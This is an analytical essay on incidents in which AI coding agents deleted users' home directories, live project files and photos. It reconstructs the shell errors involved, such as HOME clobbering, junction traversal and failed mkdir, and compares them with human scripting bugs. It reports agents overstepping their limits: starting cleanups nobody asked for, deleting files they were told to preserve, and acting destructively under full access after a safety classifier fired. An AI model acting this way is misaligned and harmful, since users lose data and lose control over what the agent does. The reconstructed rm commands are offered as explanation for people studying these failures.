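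Codex's command discarded error messages and ignored the exit status, the number a program returns to report success or failure. Codex therefore did not see the messages about missing programs, which would have been the obvious sign that Bash was executing the log.

*Data as Code* distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Here OpenAI wrote the text, Codex saved it, and the model did not misread it. The post's claim that the mistake bypassed Codex's sandbox is less convincing, because a sandbox enforced by the operating system also restricts any program that Bash starts. More likely, the session had no sandbox or the sandbox allowed changes to the home directory.

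### Which agent errors match the human ones

Claude Code deleted `~` by making the same mistake as Hansen and the programmer with the backup script. All three had a directory named `~` and typed its name without quoting or escaping it. The mistake doesn't depend on a language model, and typing `./~` would have prevented it in each case.

The PowerShell deletions also belong to the human class, since a programmer used to Bash could easily write `\"` in a PowerShell script. But agents have more opportunities to make the mistake, because their commands start as strings that the harness passes to a shell, while a person at a PowerShell prompt can type `rmdir` and a path directly. In these cases, the agent also put a second command string for `cmd` inside the first. The Mythic Society deletion involved similar nesting on Linux, where `find` started an inner shell and the outer shell expanded `$1`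 too early.

None of the agent incidents clearly repeats Bumblebee's stray space or iTunes' unquoted variable. The `X:\Nekolyst Projects` command comes closest, but only if the forum post shows it correctly. These are a few cases that users happened to report, so they are weak evidence of how often agents leave out quotation marks without causing a disaster.

In the log-file deletion, Codex had saved a session file that began with a list of the most destructive commands available, and an agent later asked to read old sessions would go straight to it. People also run the wrong file by accident, and Bash would treat backticks in their notes the same way, but their notes seldom begin with such a list.

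## Reassigned environment variables and the HOME deletions of 2026

`rm -rf "$HOME"` can delete the wrong directory if somebody has also used the name HOME for something else, even though the variable is quoted correctly and is rarely empty.

In this class of error, a script or an agent reuses a variable that has a system-wide meaning for a local purpose, such as storing the path of a scratch directory. A later command then reads the old value when its author expected the new one, or the reverse. Programmers use the term *clobbering* for overwriting a variable that other commands still rely on.

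People often make this mistake with PATH, the variable that lists the directories in which the shell looks for programs. If someone writes `PATH=/data/reports` to remember a folder, the next `ls` fails with "command not found" because the shell now looks for `ls` in `/data/reports`. They notice immediately and lose nothing. Overwriting HOME produces no such error, because the shell still finds every program and most programs run normally with an unfamiliar home directory.

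The damage depends on the value of HOME when the later command runs. If HOME still holds the scratch path when a program saves the user's settings, they go into the scratch directory and are deleted along with it. If HOME holds the real path when a script cleans up, the script deletes the user's home directory.

### Why scripts set HOME to a temporary directory

Many programs keep settings and caches in the home directory. Git reads `.gitconfig` there, and npm, which installs JavaScript packages, reads `.npmrc`. If a developer tests such a program with HOME set to their own home directory, their personal settings can affect the result, and the test may change those settings. Developers can avoid both problems by setting HOME to an empty directory.

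Git's test suite works this way. The build system Nix goes further and sets HOME to `/homeless-shelter`, a directory that does not exist, so that a build cannot depend on anything in the user's home. Some programs need a writable home directory to build, so many Nix package recipes contain the line `export HOME=$(mktemp -d)`. `mktemp -d` creates a directory with a random name and prints its path.

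A short script for an isolated test might look like this:

```
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

If `mktemp` succeeds and one shell runs all three lines in order, the last line deletes only the scratch directory. A safer version gives that directory a name of its own:

```
scratch=$(mktemp -d)
HOME="$scratch" ./run-tests
rm -rf "$scratch"
```

Here `./run-tests` and the programs it starts use the scratch directory as their home, but the shell's own HOME never changes. Git's test suite similarly stores the scratch directory's path in a variable called TRASH_DIRECTORY, copies it into HOME for the programs under test, and deletes the files using TRASH_DIRECTORY rather than HOME.

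An agent that sets HOME to a temporary directory is following ordinary practice. The risk comes from reusing the name HOME in the `rm` command.

### Matt Shumer's Mac and the other July reports

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Its most capable version, Sol, can delegate work to other models in its "ultra" mode, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). On 10 July, Matt Shumer, an investor who runs OthersideAI, wrote on X that Sol had "just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files".

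Shumer was using Ultra mode at OpenAI's invitation, and his session had been running for an hour and 21 minutes, according to Hyrax (2026), a company blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes the job as a cleanup task. A sub-agent whose role was to review the work reportedly "misexpanded" `$HOME` and ran this command:

```
rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox
```

Shumer stopped the process after `rm` had deleted most of his home directory. He acknowledged that he had turned on full-access mode (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later contacted him and offered help.

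"Misexpanded" and Hyrax's "parsing error" are both misleading terms for this. If HOME held `/Users/mattsdevbox`, the variable expanded correctly, and the question is why the sub-agent expected a different value.

The command also contains no variable. Somebody may have copied it from a list of running processes, which shows the arguments `rm` received after the shell expanded them. Or the sub-agent may have printed the value of HOME earlier and then typed the full path, in which case the confusion arose in the model's text, before the shell received the command.

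Two other developers reported losses in the same week. Joey Kudish said that Sol finished the task he had set and then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed an incorrect or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered the files from backups. The HOME variable may or may not have been at fault, since a path can be incomplete because a variable is empty or because the model typed only the first part of the path.

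On 13 July, Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had emptied the tables of his production database. The loss did not involve HOME. A screenshot shows a message from Sol that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Hyrax adds that the database belonged to a side project. The tests may have worked as intended but on the wrong database.

### OpenAI's explanation of 16 July

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, gave OpenAI's explanation on X on 16 July, after the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Willison (2026) reproduces his wording on his blog. Sottiaux said that the deletions most commonly occur under three conditions:

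1. Full-access mode is on and Codex runs "without sandboxing protections, including without auto review being enabled". Auto review is a second model that checks risky actions and can reject them.
2. The model "attempts to override the $HOME env var to define a temporary directory".
3. The model "makes an honest mistake and mistakenly deletes $HOME instead".

In the third condition, `$HOME` must refer to the directory. Deleting only the variable would leave every file in place.

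Two press reports misdescribed the model's overwriting of HOME. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says the model "accidentally" cleared the variable, which would be a different error, the empty variable of the Steam case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* calls HOME "a temporary directory variable". That variable is usually TMPDIR, and the deletions happened because HOME does not normally point to a temporary directory.

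Sottiaux did not include the command, so his account does not show how the model came to delete the real directory. His phrase "attempts to override" also leaves open whether the override took effect. If it failed, or took effect only in a different shell, a command meant for the temporary directory would have acted on the real one.

He also said such deletions happen "extremely rarely", as InfoWorld quotes him in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). One Slashdot reader objected that most people who lose files would not post about it, and that some may not be allowed to because of agreements with their employers. This is a fair objection to any estimate based on public posts. Calculating a rate from a handful of reports would also require the number of sessions in which an agent could have made the mistake.

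Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a short summary of his later statement, attributes the deletions to the reuse of system variables "like $HOME" in cleanup commands, which suggests that other variables may also have been involved. OpenAI's fixes in August included instructing Codex not to reuse such variables.

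Sottiaux's first condition concerns how much the mistake can destroy. Under the `workspace-write` sandbox, which OpenAI says is the default, Codex could delete a scratch directory in `/tmp` but not the user's home directory, unless the user had started Codex in the home directory. A sandbox doesn't keep a model from confusing two values of `HOME`.

Vaughan (2026) claims in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode with no sandbox. Sottiaux said only "most commonly", and of the three developers in Ticong's article, only Shumer is described as using that mode. Vaughan also wrongly attributes an April project deletion to Sol, which OpenAI did not release until three months later.

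### Five sequences that would delete the real directory

The following five sequences are reconstructions. Each shows a way to change HOME, or try to, and then delete the wrong files. All of them run in Bash on a Mac, where the user is ana and the home directory is `/Users/ana`.

The first needs two tool calls:

```
# (a) first call
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
./run-tests

# (a) second call
rm -rf "$HOME"
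```

Because Codex usually starts a new shell for each call, the second call gets the real HOME and `rm` receives `/Users/ana`. Neither call prints HOME, so the output doesn't show that its value has changed back.

Subagents make sequence (a) more likely. In Shumer's session, a subagent ran the deletion. If another agent had set HOME to a temporary value, the subagent could have read in a message or plan that HOME was disposable, even though HOME never had that value in the subagent's own shell.

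Sequence (b) fits on one line:

```
# (b)
HOME=/tmp/t rm -rf "$HOME"
```

Bash expands `"$HOME"` before the assignment takes effect, so `rm` receives `/Users/ana`.

It is an odd command, because `rm` has no use for HOME. A programmer or a model is more likely to write a line like this:

```
HOME=/tmp/t ./run-tests && rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The assignment applies only to `./run-tests`. HOME still has its old value in the command after `&&`, so that command deletes ana's home directory if the tests pass. If the tests fail, Bash skips the deletion.

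An inner shell can produce the same result:

```
HOME=/tmp/t bash -c "./run-tests; rm -rf $HOME"
```

When the outer shell expands `$HOME` too early, the inner shell receives `rm -rf /Users/ana`. Claude Code made this quoting mistake with `$1` when it deleted the Mythic Society's files.

In sequence (c), parentheses limit the change to a subshell:

```
# (c)
(
  export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
  ./run-tests
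)
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The parentheses are a sensible precaution because they keep the temporary HOME from affecting later commands. But the deletion runs after the parentheses close, so it uses the outer shell's HOME, which still holds the real path.

A pipeline can create the subshell less visibly:

```
mktemp -d | read -r HOME
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

`read` stores a line of input in a variable. Bash normally runs each part of a pipeline in a subshell, so `read` doesn't change the variable in the main shell, and the second line deletes the real directory. zsh, the default shell on Macs, runs the last part of a pipeline in the main shell, so the second line deletes the scratch directory. A developer who tested these lines in zsh would see them work.

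Sequence (d) starts with a failure to create the directory:

```
# (d)
export HOME=$(mktemp -d /scratch/run.XXXXXX)
./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"/*
```

`mktemp` replaces the six X's with random characters. If `/scratch` does not exist or the user cannot write to it, `mktemp` reports an error and prints no path, which leaves HOME empty. The last line then repeats the Steam error, with HOME as the empty variable.

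A contributor to FreeBSD Forums suggested preventing this by adding a fixed folder name after the variable, as in `$variable/example/*`. If the variable is undefined, the path becomes `/example/*`, which probably matches nothing.

Sequence (e) uses a `trap`, an instruction to run a command when something happens to the shell. Scripts often set a trap on EXIT so that they clean up however they end. What the trap deletes depends on when Bash expands the variable in it. Here it does so too early:

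```
# (e) before the override
trap "rm -rf '$HOME'" EXIT
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
./run-tests
```

Because the outer quotation marks are double, Bash expands `$HOME` when it reads the `trap` line. It stores the command `rm -rf '/Users/ana'` and runs it at the end, even if HOME has changed by then.

The second version expands the variable too late:

```
# (e) after the restore
real_home=$HOME
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
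trap 'rm -rf "$HOME"' EXIT
./run-tests
export HOME=$real_home
```

The single quotes delay the expansion until the script exits. By then the last line has restored the real value, so the trap deletes the real directory. If ana had pressed Ctrl-C during the tests, the script would have exited before the restore, and the trap would have deleted only the scratch directory.

Each of the main sequences becomes safe with a small edit:

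| Sequence | What `rm` receives | Edit that makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | `/Users/ana` | Put all the commands in one call |
| (b) | `/Users/ana` | Add a semicolon after `/tmp/t` |
| (c) | `/Users/ana` | Move the `rm` line inside the parentheses |
| (d) | Everything in `/` | Remove `/*` from the last line |
| (e) | `/Users/ana` | Exchange the single and double quotes in the trap |

Using a separate variable name, such as `scratch`, would also make (a), (b), (c) and (e) harmless. HOME is dangerous because it still points to the user's home directory if the override fails, whereas a new variable has no earlier value. Only (d) would still do damage, because of the `/*` after the variable.

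Sequence (a) seems the most likely explanation for Shumer's loss. It needs no unusual syntax, follows from how Codex starts processes, and fits a session with several agents. Sequence (d) is the least likely of the five. On a Mac, `/*` expands to a list that starts with `/Applications` and `/Library`, while the reported command named only the home directory. Sequence (d) would fit Techzine's paraphrase, in which the model clears the variable, but not Sottiaux's own words.

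The damage is the same in (a), (b), (c) and (e), because `rm` receives the same path in each. A record of the commands could show which case occurred, but Codex by default keeps its session files inside the home directory, where the same deletion may destroy them.

PowerShell offers another route on Windows. It defines its own `$HOME`, which scripts cannot ordinarily overwrite, and it ignores capital letters in variable names:

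```
$home = "C:\temp\t"
Remove-Item -Recurse -Force $home
```

The first line fails with an error, but by default PowerShell continues to the second, which deletes the user's real profile folder. This sequence would match the phrase "attempts to override" very closely. It cannot explain what happened on Shumer's Mac, but OpenAI did not say which operating systems the other reports came from.

### Sebastien Guillemot's deletion test

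On 26 August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot reported that Claude had deleted the home directory on his development machine while testing a script meant to prevent such deletions. He lost 700 gigabytes and a week's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The article's headline attributes the deletion to a "fatal variable collision", but Guillemot's account doesn't mention one.

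Guillemot (2026) wrote in a thread on X that coding agents had been filling his disk with files in `/tmp`. He asked Claude Fable 5 to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and to delete that part afterwards. Fable pointed out that somebody might leave an agent open in a terminal for a week, and the cleanup could then delete files the agent was still using. It wrote a script to detect running agents, partly by reading their command lines. Guillemot told it the script seemed too complicated.

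Fable then started an adversarial review that Guillemot had not asked for, in which a new copy of the model looks for faults in the work. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and Claude Code switched first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, both less capable models. Opus 4.8 noticed that deleting a path that passes through a symbolic link in `/tmp` could delete files stored elsewhere, so it wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to delete only things inside `/tmp`.

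Opus 4.8 tried to delete HOME with the script to prove that it worked. "It didn't work", Guillemot wrote. He found `/tmp` still full of the files he had wanted to remove. Many of his other files were on GitHub, and Codex pieced together fragments of the rest from Git data, session logs and other copies on the disk.

Read literally, the thread describes a faulty safeguard. Opus 4.8 gave the script a directory, and the script deleted it when it should have refused. This could have happened without any variable changing its value.

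The press account is different. According to 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), a Chinese news report, the safeguard passed its test and correctly identified both `/tmp` and the home directory as forbidden targets. The deletion happened afterwards, when Opus 4.8 cleaned up the test's temporary files. It reused a variable name from the test, and the variable still held the home directory's path. 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Tom's Hardware, gives the same explanation more briefly.

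None of these reports names the variable or prints the code. The following reconstruction would fit:

```
target=$(mktemp -d)
./safe-delete "$target"
for target in /tmp "$HOME"; do
  ./safe-delete "$target"
done
rm -rf "$target"
```

The first two lines check that the script deletes a directory it is allowed to delete. The loop checks that the script refuses to delete two others. The last line is meant to remove whatever remains of the temporary directory. But a shell loop leaves its variable set to the last item, so after the loop `target` holds the path of the user's home directory, such as `/Users/ana`. `rm` deletes that directory and leaves `/tmp` alone, which matches what Guillemot found.

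On this account, the model stored the home directory's path in an ordinary variable that a later line treated as temporary. HOME kept its correct value throughout, whereas in the GPT-5.6 deletions the model tried to store a temporary path in HOME itself. The error is still clobbering, but it falls just outside the class that Sottiaux described because the variable had no system-wide meaning.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. "It didn't work" could refer to the whole exercise instead of the safeguard, in which case a collision in the cleanup would still be possible. But Guillemot also wrote that "The sandbox didn't work", which suggests that "it" meant the safeguard. The press account is more specific and better explains why `/tmp` survived. 24 Канал agrees with it but adds little evidence, since it relies on Tom's Hardware. A collision is therefore the best available explanation, but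 it remains unconfirmed without the code.

In both accounts, Opus 4.8 used the real home directory as a test target, and that choice was a separate mistake. A test of a safeguard has to allow for the possibility that the safeguard fails. Opus 4.8 could have made an empty directory and told the script, for the length of the test, that this was the home directory:

```
fake_home=$(mktemp -d)
HOME="$fake_home" ./safe-delete "$fake_home"
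```

The legitimate use of a temporary HOME is to test whether the script refuses to delete its home directory. If the script failed the test, it would delete only an empty folder. The folder would also need to be outside `/tmp`, because the script was allowed to delete things there. A later collision would have been harmless too, because the variable would have held the path of the temporary home.

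If the press account is right, another mistake was that the cleanup line evidently did not use the safe delete script. The script had just passed its test by refusing to delete the home directory, but it could not stop an ordinary `rm` on the next line.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, and 24 Канал thinks Fable 5 might have detected the collision. 凤凰网 reports that developers had already complained about such switches, which last for the rest of a session, and that one had written a script to pause Claude Code whenever they happen. Changing models in the middle of a risky task is a reasonable concern, but there is no comparable run in which Fable 5 completed this test safely, and Fable 5 itself deleted the Mythic Society's files in July.

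## Correct commands aimed at the wrong place

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` on a developer's Windows computer and deleted his profile, the Windows equivalent of a home directory. The command had no variables or wildcards and was quoted correctly, so `rm` received exactly the path Opus 5 had written.

In these errors, the shell runs the command as written, but the agent is wrong about the file system. A path may lead through a link to files stored somewhere else. A directory that an earlier command was supposed to create may not exist. Or the agent may mistake one directory for another. Better quoting does not prevent these errors, because the shell already reads the command correctly.

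### Links that lead out of a directory

Most programs can ignore symbolic links, because the operating system follows them automatically. A program that deletes a directory recursively has to handle them explicitly. It must empty the directory first, so it lists the contents, deletes the files and repeats this in every subdirectory. When it finds a link to another directory, it can either remove the link or follow it and delete the files in that directory. `rm -r` removes the link. `find` doesn't follow links either, unless it is run with the `-L` option.

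This protects only against links that `rm` encounters while descending through a directory. If `current` is a link to a directory, `rm -rf current/*` empties that directory and leaves the link in place, because Bash expands `current/*` into paths that already go through the link.

Besides symbolic links, Windows has an older type of link called a junction, which always points to a directory. Any user can create a junction, whereas creating a symbolic link normally requires administrator rights or a developer setting. Most programs show a junction as an ordinary folder.

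The Windows command `rmdir /s` removes a junction without entering it, but a script that does its own recursion has to check for junctions itself. A check for symbolic links can miss them. In Python, for example, `os.path.islink` returns false for a junction, and there was no built-in test for junctions until 2023.

People ran into this problem long before coding agents existed. In Windows XP, a user who deleted a junction in the file manager could lose the files in the folder it pointed to.

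### Claude Code and the 614 junctions

In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files through junctions. A developer called Craig had asked it to repair his software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working version unchanged.

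Craig gave Claude Code 11 repair tasks, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a set of copied files on which the agent tested its repairs. According to the developer's analysis, reported in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so Claude Code wrote its own to delete the old copy.

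The mirror contained 614 junctions that led to the live project, and the script followed them. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project, which Craig had told the agent to leave alone. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

Antipov adds that the script left the junctions themselves in place and emptied the folders behind them. A script does this if it deletes files but not folders. None of the reports prints Claude Code's script, but a few lines of Python would have the same effect:

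```
for folder, subfolders, files in os.walk("mirror"):
    for name in files:
        os.remove(os.path.join(folder, name))
```

`os.walk` visits a directory and everything below it. By default it doesn't enter symbolic links, but it has long entered junctions. If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `C:\live\prices`, the script finds `mirror\prices\2019.csv` and deletes the only copy of that file, which is stored in `C:\live\prices`.

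SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the agent treated the junctions as actual folders. The instruction to leave the live files alone didn't help because Claude Code could follow it only for files it knew were live, and every path in the script began with the mirror's name. Deleting the old mirror was a reasonable step in the task Craig had set, although TechRadar describes the agent as "going rogue".

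The mirror was also a poor safeguard before anyone deleted it, because it contained junctions to the live project. A test that wrote to a file behind one of them would have changed the live version. It is unclear whether Craig or Claude Code created the junctions.

The script also damaged the project's Git repository. Git stores file contents in a database inside the `.git` folder and keeps a separate list of file names, called the index. The index survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of files but couldn't restore them. Craig had no current copy on a remote server.

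Claude Code told him what had happened only after the script had finished, in a message that began by asking him to stop and read. All the figures come from his account, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The Reddit post has since disappeared, possibly because it included a photograph of a screen, as InternetUA suggests. That reason would have no bearing on whether the account was accurate.

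### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost a user's files by moving them to a folder it had failed to create. The user, Anuraag Gupta, described himself as a "curious product manager" and not a developer, according to Slashdot. He wanted to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

Gemini could not rename the directory it was working in, so it sensibly proposed creating a new one and moving the files there. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the `mkdir` command failed, but Gemini ran the move commands as if it had succeeded.

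The moves did damage because the Windows command `move` both moves files and renames them. Suppose the files are `a.txt` and `b.txt`, and the destination is `project`:

1. If `project` is a directory, `move a.txt project` puts the file inside it as `project\a.txt`.
2. If nothing called `project` exists, the same command renames `a.txt` to `project`. It reports success in both cases.
3. `move b.txt project` now finds a file called `project`. If it replaces that file, the contents of `a.txt` are gone.

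Each further move overwrites the previous file, so only the last file survives, under the name of the missing folder. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a case where all but one file was lost this way and attempts to undo this failed.

Whether step 3 destroys anything depends on which shell runs the command and how:

| Command for the second file | What happens to the existing file `project` |
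|---|---|
| `move b.txt project`, typed at a `cmd` prompt | `cmd` asks before replacing it |
| `move b.txt project`, in a `cmd` batch script | `cmd` replaces it |
| `Move-Item b.txt project`, in PowerShell | PowerShell refuses, unless the command includes `-Force` |
| `mv b.txt project`, in Bash | `mv` normally replaces it |

A wildcard would not have caused the loss in `cmd`, because `move *.txt project` stops with an error if several files match and `project` is not a directory. The accepted explanation therefore works only if Gemini moved the files one at a time and nothing asked for confirmation. In a Hacker News thread reproduced on the website frontpage, a commenter quotes Gupta's warning that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and had written his analysis with the help of AI. Overwriting remains the best explanation for why one file survived, but nobody seems to have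 tested it on his computer.

It's also unclear why Gemini didn't detect the failed `mkdir`. Its message to Gupta said the command had "likely failed silently", but `mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails and nothing when it succeeds. If Gemini CLI dropped the error message and the exit status, the model would have received the same empty result whether `mkdir` succeeded or failed, and the harness would be at fault. If Gemini CLI passed them on, the model didn't act on them. The first explanation is plausible, because another commenter in the thread had seen coding tools that didn't report to the model whether a terminal command had failed.

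The hazard is an old one for people too. Anyone who mistypes a folder's name in `mv report.txt archvie` gets a renamed file and no warning. In Bash, two small additions prevent both the renaming and the overwriting:

```
mkdir project && mv a.txt b.txt project/
```

With `&&`, a failed `mkdir` also stops the move, and the slash after `project` makes `mv` refuse if there is no such directory.

### Directories mistaken for something else

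The home directory deletion of December 2025 involved neither a link nor a missing directory. According to Docker, the user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Willison (2025) reproduces the command that deleted most of the user's Mac:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three arguments are directories that a repository typically contains. The last is the user's home directory, which the shell expanded as usual. `rm` deletes its arguments in order, so it removed the three small directories and then began deleting the home directory.

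Willison quotes an explanation from Claude, which read the user's log afterwards and concluded that Claude Code had "accidentally included" the `~/`. The log is good evidence of which command ran, but much weaker evidence of why the agent wrote it. The deletion could instead have been an escaping error. Some listings print a slash after every directory's name, so a repository with a directory named `~`, like the one Claude Code tried to remove that November, would produce exactly these four items. But no account of the case mentions such a directory, so a stray argument is the simpler explanation.

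A user asked Opus 5 to make a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent believed it had put the backup in the wrong directory and ran `rm -rf` to remove it. The command deleted the user's profile directory. The user said Opus 5 then replied, "Sorry, typo." He also wrote that it had deleted "my entire drive", but the command targeted only the profile directory.

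Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows. Such a shell writes `C:\Users\` as `/c/Users/`. Opus 5 apparently expected the Windows form and mistook `/c/Users/` for a misplaced backup.

This is plausible, but it leaves open why Opus 5 thought that the backup had gone to the wrong place. One possible answer is that it really had. Git Bash and an ordinary Windows program interpret the same path differently:

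| Program that reads `/c/Users/harih/` | Directory it refers to |
|---|---|
| Git Bash | `C:\Users\harih\` |
| Python for Windows, working on the C: drive | `C:\c\Users\harih\` |

Opus 5 may have written the backup with a Python script, although the report in Tom's Hardware does not mention one. If the script contained the Git Bash form of the path, Python would have created a new folder called `c` at the root of the drive and put the backup inside it. Opus 5 would then have been right that the backup was misplaced, but the same path used with `rm` in Git Bash referred to the real profile. The correct path for the deletion would have been `/c/c/Users/harih/`, a difference of two characters, which fits the word "typo".

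In early 2026, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Docker reports that the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The agent may have misidentified the folder's contents, or it may have identified them correctly and exceeded its permission anyway. The case belongs in this class only if the first explanation is right.

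### Shell bugs, slips and mistakes

The junction and Gemini CLI cases would fit entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of programming faults that security engineers use. One entry covers programs that follow links they should not, and another covers programs that do not check whether an operation succeeded. A reviewer could find either fault by reading the code, without knowing what was on the disk.

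The `~/` and Opus 5 commands have no such fault. `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` would be the correct command for an administrator removing a former employee's profile. A reviewer can tell from the text alone that the command is dangerous, but would need to know what the author wanted to delete to tell whether it is wrong.

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason drew a distinction in human error research that can help classify these cases. In a *slip*, a person carries out a suitable plan wrongly, like a driver who means to indicate but switches on the wipers. In a *mistake*, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong, often because it rested on a false belief.

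| Case | Programming fault | Slip or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 614 junctions | Script follows links | Mistake: the agent took live files for copies |
| Gemini CLI | Nothing checks the result of `mkdir` | Mistake: the agent believed the folder existed |
| `~/` argument | None | Probably a slip |
| Opus 5 | None | Mistake, or a slip if "typo" was accurate |
| Family photographs | None | Unclear |

Every case in this class can be classified as a slip or a mistake except the photographs, where too little is known. This distinction doesn't replace a classification of shell bugs, because it applies to errors from every class. According to the press account of the Guillemot case, for example, the agent made a mistake about what a variable held, and the shell error was clobbering. Knowing that this was a mistake doesn't tell a programmer which line to change.

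The distinction between slips and mistakes is harder to apply to a model than to a person, because it depends on what whoever issued the command intended. The clearest evidence of intent is what the model wrote before it ran the command. A commenter in the thread on frontpage posted part of a session in which Claude said it would remove an unused function, searched for the function, and then deleted the whole file `main.rs`. It immediately wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored the file from version control. In Norman and Reason's terms this was a slip, although Claude called it a mistake, because the stated plan was fine and the action didn't match it.

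A model's later account of what it did is less reliable. One commenter in the same thread argued that asking an agent why it did something is pointless, because it will only imitate the answer a person might give. The commenter who had posted the `main.rs` session replied that the model can at least reread the record of the session, which may include text that the user cannot see. Both points are partly right. The record can show that Opus 5 ran a certain command after a certain backup, but the word "typo" adds little, because a model might use it to apologise for either a slip or a mistake.

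Slips and mistakes also call for different checks. An agent can catch a slip by comparing the command with its own plan, as Claude did with `main.rs`, although it needs to do so before the command runs. That comparison can't catch a mistake, because the command matches the plan, so the agent has to look at the file system instead.

### Looking before deleting

Before deleting a directory, many experienced users check it by typing `ls` with the path and reading the output. They then recall the command and change `ls` to `rm`. The path stays the same, so the listing shows what `rm` would delete.

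In the `~/` case, `ls tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` would have listed the contents of the home directory as well as the three project folders. In the Opus 5 case, `ls "/c/Users/harih/"` would have shown folders such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads, which do not look like a backup that an agent made minutes earlier. If Gemini CLI had listed the parent directory after running `mkdir`, the output would have contained no new folder.

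The listing has to use the path exactly as it is written in the delete command. The programmer who wiped their home directory while removing a folder named `~` had seen that folder in a listing of the parent directory. `ls ~` would have shown the real home directory.

An ordinary listing is less useful for finding the junctions. `dir` in `cmd` labels each junction and prints its target, but only for the folder it lists, so looking only at the top level of the mirror could have missed junctions deeper down. `dir /al /s mirror` searches the whole tree for links. Claude Code could also have run its script once, printing each path instead of deleting it. The script would have printed 55,550 paths for a mirror that held 7,332 files of its own.

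Agents can run all of these commands, and they often list directories while exploring a project. But a person usually recognises their own files and knows which ones matter, while an agent has only the names and what it has learned from the conversation. In the thread on frontpage, another user describes how Claude started on a task that his list already marked as finished. It deleted all the files in a directory of database code and wrote new ones. When he asked why, it replied that it had seen that the directory already contained files, so it deleted them.

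## Do agents repeat the errors found in shell-script studies?

Claude Code deleted a home directory with `rm -rf ~`, and at least two programmers had made the same mistake before it. Matches like this suggest that agents learned their errors from people. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models learn to write shell commands from scripts that people wrote.
2. Many of those scripts contain the kinds of error described so far.
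3. Models reproduce patterns that occur often in their training data.
4. Agents should therefore make the same errors as people, and make the most common ones most often.

If this *inheritance argument* is right, we can start predicting how agents will fail by counting the errors in human scripts. Researchers have counted such errors for other purposes since at least 2007.

### Errors in human scripts

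The largest count comes from Dong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bash in the Wild*. They ran the linter ShellCheck on 1,352,768 Bash scripts from 516,659 public GitHub repositories. ShellCheck gave at least one non-style warning for 80.9% of the scripts. In a separate collection of 14,387 scripts from the 1,000 most popular shell repositories, the figure was 53.5%.

These were the five most common warnings in the larger collection:

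| Share of scripts | Problem |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | `cd` without a check that it succeeded |
| 20.9% | `$(...)` without quotes, so that Bash may split its output |
| 12% | `read` without the option that preserves backslashes |
| 8.7% | A declaration that hides whether the command inside it failed |
| 6% | A list without quotes, so that Bash may split its items again |

About 38% of the scripts use `cd`, and roughly half of those contain an unchecked `cd`. If models copy whatever is most frequent, they could easily pick up this error.

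The list omits ShellCheck's warning about ordinary unquoted variables, the error found in Apple's iTunes installer. Dong and colleagues use that warning as an example elsewhere in the paper but don't explain why it isn't on the list, so the list can't be used to judge how common the error is.

The 80.9% figure may also be too high. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so Dong and colleagues ran 25,000 queries, each for a narrow range of file sizes. Short scripts are so numerous that this method probably still missed many of them, and longer scripts tended to have more warnings.

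Dong and colleagues then looked at errors that developers had noticed and fixed. They sampled 200 code changes whose descriptions contained a word such as "bug" or "fix", and three people who knew Bash well sorted the repairs by hand. Most of the repairs, 122, concerned the logic of the particular application. Another 57 concerned the misuse of Bash or its commands:

- Nine were quoting errors.
- Eight involved files and directories, mostly because a script assumed that something existed.
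- Command options, permissions and error handling accounted for six each.
- The other 22 didn't fit any of these groups.

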